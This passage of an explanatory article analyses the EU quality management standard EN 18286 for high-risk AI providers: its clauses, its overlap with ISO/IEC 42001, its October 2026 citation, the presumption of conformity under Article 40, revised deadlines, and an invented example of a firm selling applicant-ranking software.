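Clause 7 deals with resources, competence and communication. Staff must understand the legal requirements and the intended purpose of each system, and the provider needs procedures for answering requests from authorities. But under the checklist the Commission planned to use in its review, a harmonised standard should set requirements for products rather than for a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard cannot follow that advice, because Article 17 lists resources among the things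 it must cover.

Clause 10 requires regular reviews of whether the system works, and an extra review if the investigation of a serious incident finds the system inadequate. The draft also allows, but does not require, providers to set up a channel for staff to report concerns confidentially or anonymously.

### From design to incident reporting

The product clauses are more demanding. The provider must define the sorting tool's intended purpose before designing it and run a risk management system throughout the tool's life. The provider can use prEN 18228, the planned European standard on AI risk management, for that system but does not have to.

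The provider then turns the law into requirements that engineers can work with (8.3). These must be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of contradictions. For example, the Act's general rule on human oversight might become a requirement that recruiters must be able to see why the tool rejected an applicant and reverse the decision.

Under Clause 8.4, verification means testing whether the tool meets its specifications, while validation also means checking whether the requirements suit the intended purpose. A tool could rank applications exactly as specified and still fail validation because nobody considered applicants who had taken time off to raise children. For both, the provider must set the limits for an acceptable result in its test plans. It must complete validation before the tool goes on the market, and validate again afterwards at intervals it chooses.

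Clause 8 also covers data, from collection to deletion or archiving. It requires each system to have technical documentation for auditors and authorities, and instructions that its users can understand. The draft's provisions on environmental effects are only recommendations.

The draft also does not require providers to consult the people an AI system affects. Annex A recommends involving them from the start, and an example in clause 8.4 calls it "essential" to consult workers when developing recruitment systems. But examples in a standard create no duties, and the clause itself states only that providers "should consider" consultation.

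Clause 9 applies once the system leaves the provider. The provider must be able to trace each version to the companies that received it. It must also check its suppliers, including those that provide models, training data or data labelling.

Changes to a system need review because a "substantial modification" has legal consequences. This is broadly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Under clause 9.3, a provider whose system keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance, test them and set limits for acceptable results. The draft allows such changes to count as planned maintenance.

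Post-market monitoring lasts until the system is no longer in use (9.4). The provider collects information from customers, logs and complaints, and must also draw on feedback from affected people. If the provider needs its customers' help to monitor the system, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions where they are needed to reduce risk.

Once the provider has established a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or considers one reasonably plausible, it must report to the authorities immediately and at the latest within the following periods (9.5):

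| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Incidents involving critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| All other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. Serious incidents include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the sorting tool could be reportable even though nobody was physically hurt.

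### What EN 18286 borrows from ISO/IEC 42001

The drafters reused parts of the international standard and marked them in notes. The rules on management's duties, the quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001 clauses 5.1, 5.2 and 6.2. The optional channel for reporting concerns comes from Annex B of the same standard.

The two standards match most closely on corrective action, the steps a company takes when it finds that it has not met a requirement. Clause 9.6.1 of the draft modifies clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, and clause 9.6.2 copies part of clause 10.2 word for word. The copied part requires records of what went wrong, what the company did about it and the result. A company that already keeps such records for ISO/IEC 42001 could use the same form for both standards. It would still have to follow the other rules of EN 18286, such as telling authorities,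 importers or customers about certain failures.

Annex D lists corresponding clauses, mostly by heading. It pairs "Product realization" in EN 18286 with "Operation" in ISO/IEC 42001, although the European clause contains detailed rules on design and testing that the international one lacks. It lists no counterpart for the compliance strategy or for the whole of clause 9.

The draft's table for ISO 9001, which is not about AI, is almost identical. The match therefore comes more from the common layout of management system standards than from shared rules on AI. The tables give clause 4.2 of EN 18286 the title used in the ISO standards, "Understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties", but the clause is actually called "Identifying regulatory requirements". A company relying on the table could easily assume that its existing analysis of stakeholders' expectations was enough.

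### Changes after the enquiry

The final text is more clearly about high-risk AI than the draft, whose scope covered organisations that provide AI systems in general. CEN's final wording adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. According to Naderi and colleagues, a note in the final draft can also be read as limiting "provider" to providers of high-risk systems.

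Some clause numbers changed too. BSI's analysis refers to clauses 7.4, 8.9 and 9.7, none of which existed in the October draft. Companies that prepared using the draft should check their clause references before an audit.

The final text also drops the draft's separate clause on improvement (10.3) and removes the word "improvement" from the scope. The clause only recommended that providers continually improve their quality management system, so dropping it removes no requirement. But the change widens the gap with ISO/IEC 42001, which requires continual improvement even from organisations that already meet all its other requirements. Article 17 requires providers to comply with the Act, but not to keep improving beyond that.

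## What the citation of October 2026 changed

The Commission adopted Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 12 October 2026 and published it in the Official Journal two days later. This made EN 18286 a cited harmonised standard but did not change the legal status of EN ISO/IEC 42001. Digital Policy Alert lists the decision as one on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

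The Commission cited EN 18286 without restriction, accepting the standard's own account of which legal requirements it covers. A restriction would have withheld the presumption of conformity from clauses the Commission considered inadequate. A member state or the European Parliament can still formally object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What a provider may presume

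The map is Table ZA.1 in Annex ZA. The contents list of the DIN draft (2026) marks this annex as "informative", which means it places no requirements on providers. It still matters to them because it sets the limits of the presumption.

The table covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up a system's technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. It does not cover the rest of Article 11(1), which sets out what the documentation must contain. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore cannot presume that its technical documentation is complete.

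Some rows of the table have conditions. The row on risk management applies only if the provider has a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. This condition probably exists because EN 18286 leaves most of the detail of that system to providers or to the planned standard prEN 18228, and M/613 did not let JTC 21 claim coverage merely by pointing to another standard. If an authority finds that a provider's risk management falls short of Article 9, the provider also loses the presumption of conformity with the risk management part of Article 17.

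The table does not cover paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 17, which adapt the duty to small companies, sectoral quality systems and financial institutions. So a small company that simplifies its procedures cannot use the standard to prove that the simplification is proportionate, and a medical device maker that adds the Act's requirements to its existing quality system must show for itself that the combination works.

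The largest limit is that EN 18286 covers how a provider works, not whether its AI systems meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers who want a presumption of conformity with those requirements need other cited standards. A company could follow EN 18286 closely and still sell a biased system. An authority might then use that system as evidence against the company's quality management, since Article 17 requires the quality management system to ensure compliance with the Act.

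Article 40 bases the presumption on conformity with the standard, so a provider does not need a certificate to benefit from it. A certificate for EN 18286 would only be evidence that the provider conforms.

### The gap in Article 40

It is unclear whether the Act allows a presumption of conformity for quality management. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter", which are in Articles 8 to 15, but the quality management requirements are in Article 17, which is in Section 3.

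The first sentence of Article 11(1) is in Section 2, so the presumption for that row of Table ZA.1 is not in doubt. The standard exists because of Article 17, and the presumption is uncertain for all the rows on that article.

There are good arguments for the strict reading. Article 40(1) refers to AI systems that conform to standards, and a quality management system is a set of company procedures. The same paragraph also grants a presumption for certain "obligations" of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so the legislators evidently could have included obligations for providers of high-risk systems but did not. The European Commission itself described the presumption in recital 4 of M/613 as covering Articles 9 to 15, although the same document requested a standard for Article 17.

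The Commission has, however, consistently treated quality management as a subject for harmonised standards. Its *General FAQ* lists quality management alongside risk management and human oversight, and explains the presumption of conformity without making an exception for it. It would also be odd to request a harmonised standard, check it against the law and publish its reference if the standard could not help a provider show compliance with the relevant article.

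The Digital Omnibus strengthens this broader reading. Its addition to Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and EU product law. These standards are meant to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3. Recital 21 also refers to published standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". Both passages make little sense unless a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Section 3.

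But the new passage is an instruction about future standards, and a law's recitals cannot extend its articles. The legislators left Article 40(1) unchanged, although they amended the next paragraph. They may have thought the point was obvious, or nobody may have raised it.

There is little commentary on the question. adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written before the citation, says that the standard "will hopefully confer" a presumption for Article 17, subject to publication in the Official Journal, which has now happened. The article does not discuss the wording of Article 40.

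The question remains open, but the broader reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Commission has acted on it and the legislators have since written as if it were correct. The Court of Justice could confirm that reading, or the legislators could add Section 3 to Article 40(1). Until then, a cautious provider would keep enough evidence to defend its quality management system without relying on the presumption. This should take little extra work, since EN 18286 requires most of the same records. Even on the strict reading, an authority would have to explain why procedures that the Commission had checked against Article 17 were not good enough.

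The position may be clearer for machinery. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 17 on quality management. Until machinery has its own AI standards, AI systems that comply with standards cited under the AI Act benefit from a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. EN 18286 could then count towards the new quality management requirements, depending on how the Commission words them.

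### Later deadlines and lighter duties

The presumption has little immediate use, because Article 17 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Providers of Annex III systems have almost fourteen months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of their obligations.

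Some of the Commission's guidance will arrive late in that period:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining the Act's quality management with systems under EU product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules on where equivalent product law can replace parts of the Act, including Article 17 |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and a voluntary template for post-market monitoring plans |
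| 2 December 2027 | High-risk obligations for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk obligations for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A company that waits for the monitoring template will have three months to use it before the Annex III obligations begin.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This is much more useful for a device that stays the same for years than for software that the provider keeps redesigning.

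The Digital Omnibus also allowed more companies to meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way. Previously, only microenterprises could do so. Small and medium-sized enterprises now can too, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises, which are broadly companies tied to them by significant ownership. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements qualify, but the law sets no deadline for them. The simplification does not lower the requirements for the AI systems themselves.

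### An invented example: software that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical firm has 60 employees and no ownership ties to other companies. It sells software that ranks job applicants and is built on an outside supplier's language model. A certification body has certified the firm's AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, and the certificate covers the development and support of this software.

The software is high-risk because Annex III covers hiring and employment, which CEN-CENELEC names among the key examples. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal data almost certainly counts as profiling. The firm's obligations therefore start on 2 December 2027. If it has sold the software before then, it could rely on the exception for existing systems until it makes a significant design change.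 Replacing the language model might well be such a change, and it would be unwise for the firm to plan on never replacing it.

Most of the firm's existing work remains useful. The table of corresponding clauses in Annex D of EN 18286 gives a first, rough guide to it. A reasonable division would be:

| What the firm has under ISO/IEC 42001 | How far it can reuse this | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
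| Document control, training records, internal audits and management reviews | Largely | The Act's requirements as a subject of training and audits |
| Records of failures and corrections | Largely | Rules on when to inform authorities and customers |
| AI system impact assessment | As a source of information | Risk management that meets Article 9 |
| Controls on development and data | As a starting point | Specific requirements, test limits and results for the software |
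| Checks on suppliers | Partly | A written agreement with the supplier of the language model |
| Statement of applicability | As an index of procedures | Procedures for every aspect of Article 17(1), including any the firm had excluded |

Article 25 of the Act separately requires the supplier agreement, which must specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The firm should start on it early, because a small customer may have little power to get information about a large company's model.

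The firm also needs some procedures that ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. It must write a strategy for complying with the Act, decide who deals with the authorities, and prepare to report serious incidents within the legal deadlines. It can write these procedures once and use them for all its products.

Other work applies only to the ranking software, starting with its specifications and tests. One test might compare how the software ranks men and women with equivalent qualifications. To check for ethnic bias, the firm may use sensitive personal data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

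The firm then needs technical documentation, instructions for employers and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. As a small company, it may use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission has to provide. If it later launches a second high-risk product, such as one that recommends employees for promotion, it can keep its general procedures but must repeat the product-specific work.

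#### With EN 18286

If the firm applies EN 18286 in full, it may presume that its quality management system meets Article 17(1), subject to the conditions in Table ZA.1 and the doubt about Article 40. It still has to show that the software ranks applicants fairly and that recruiters can oversee it properly, through its tests and documentation or through other harmonised standards once the Commission has cited them.

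The firm checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to approve the software before sale, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves notified bodies. The first outsider to examine the firm's compliance may be a national authority, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains. The presumption would help the firm most during that examination.

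#### Without EN 18286

The firm can also comply without the standard. It could list the thirteen aspects of Article 17(1) and, for each one, identify the procedure that covers it, the person responsible and records showing that staff follow it. It could use its ISO/IEC 42001 system as the framework and add procedures for whatever is missing. For incident reporting, for example, the firm might show the authority its written procedure, staff training records and the results of a practice exercise.

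This might suit a firm that already has a system its staff know well. But the firm would have to defend both its choice of method and how it applied it, and national authorities might disagree about whether the method is adequate. The firm could also apply only parts of EN 18286, because Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to parts of harmonised standards. It would then have to prove compliance itself only for the parts it left out.

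### What the existing certificate proves

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a national authority evidence of organised management within the certified scope, and it may make the firm's other records more credible. It does not create a presumption of conformity with any part of the Act, and the authority does not have to accept it as proof that the firm complies with Article 17.

The underlying records are likely to be more persuasive than the certificate. If an authority asked how the firm noticed and fixed a drop in accuracy, the firm could answer directly with a dated test report, the decision to withdraw the faulty version and the messages sent to employers. A certificate would show only that auditors had been satisfied with the management system in general.

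Where the legislators wanted compliance with other rules to count under the AI Act, they wrote this into the law. For example, the Digital Omnibus added a rule that high-risk systems meeting certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, are deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The AI Act contains no similar rule for ISO/IEC 42001.

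The certificate can still be worth keeping for commercial reasons. BSI (2026) describes EN 18286 as "not a replacement for 42001". BSI earns money from both standards, but customers outside the EU may well keep asking for the international certificate, and EU customers may want assurance about AI that is not high-risk.
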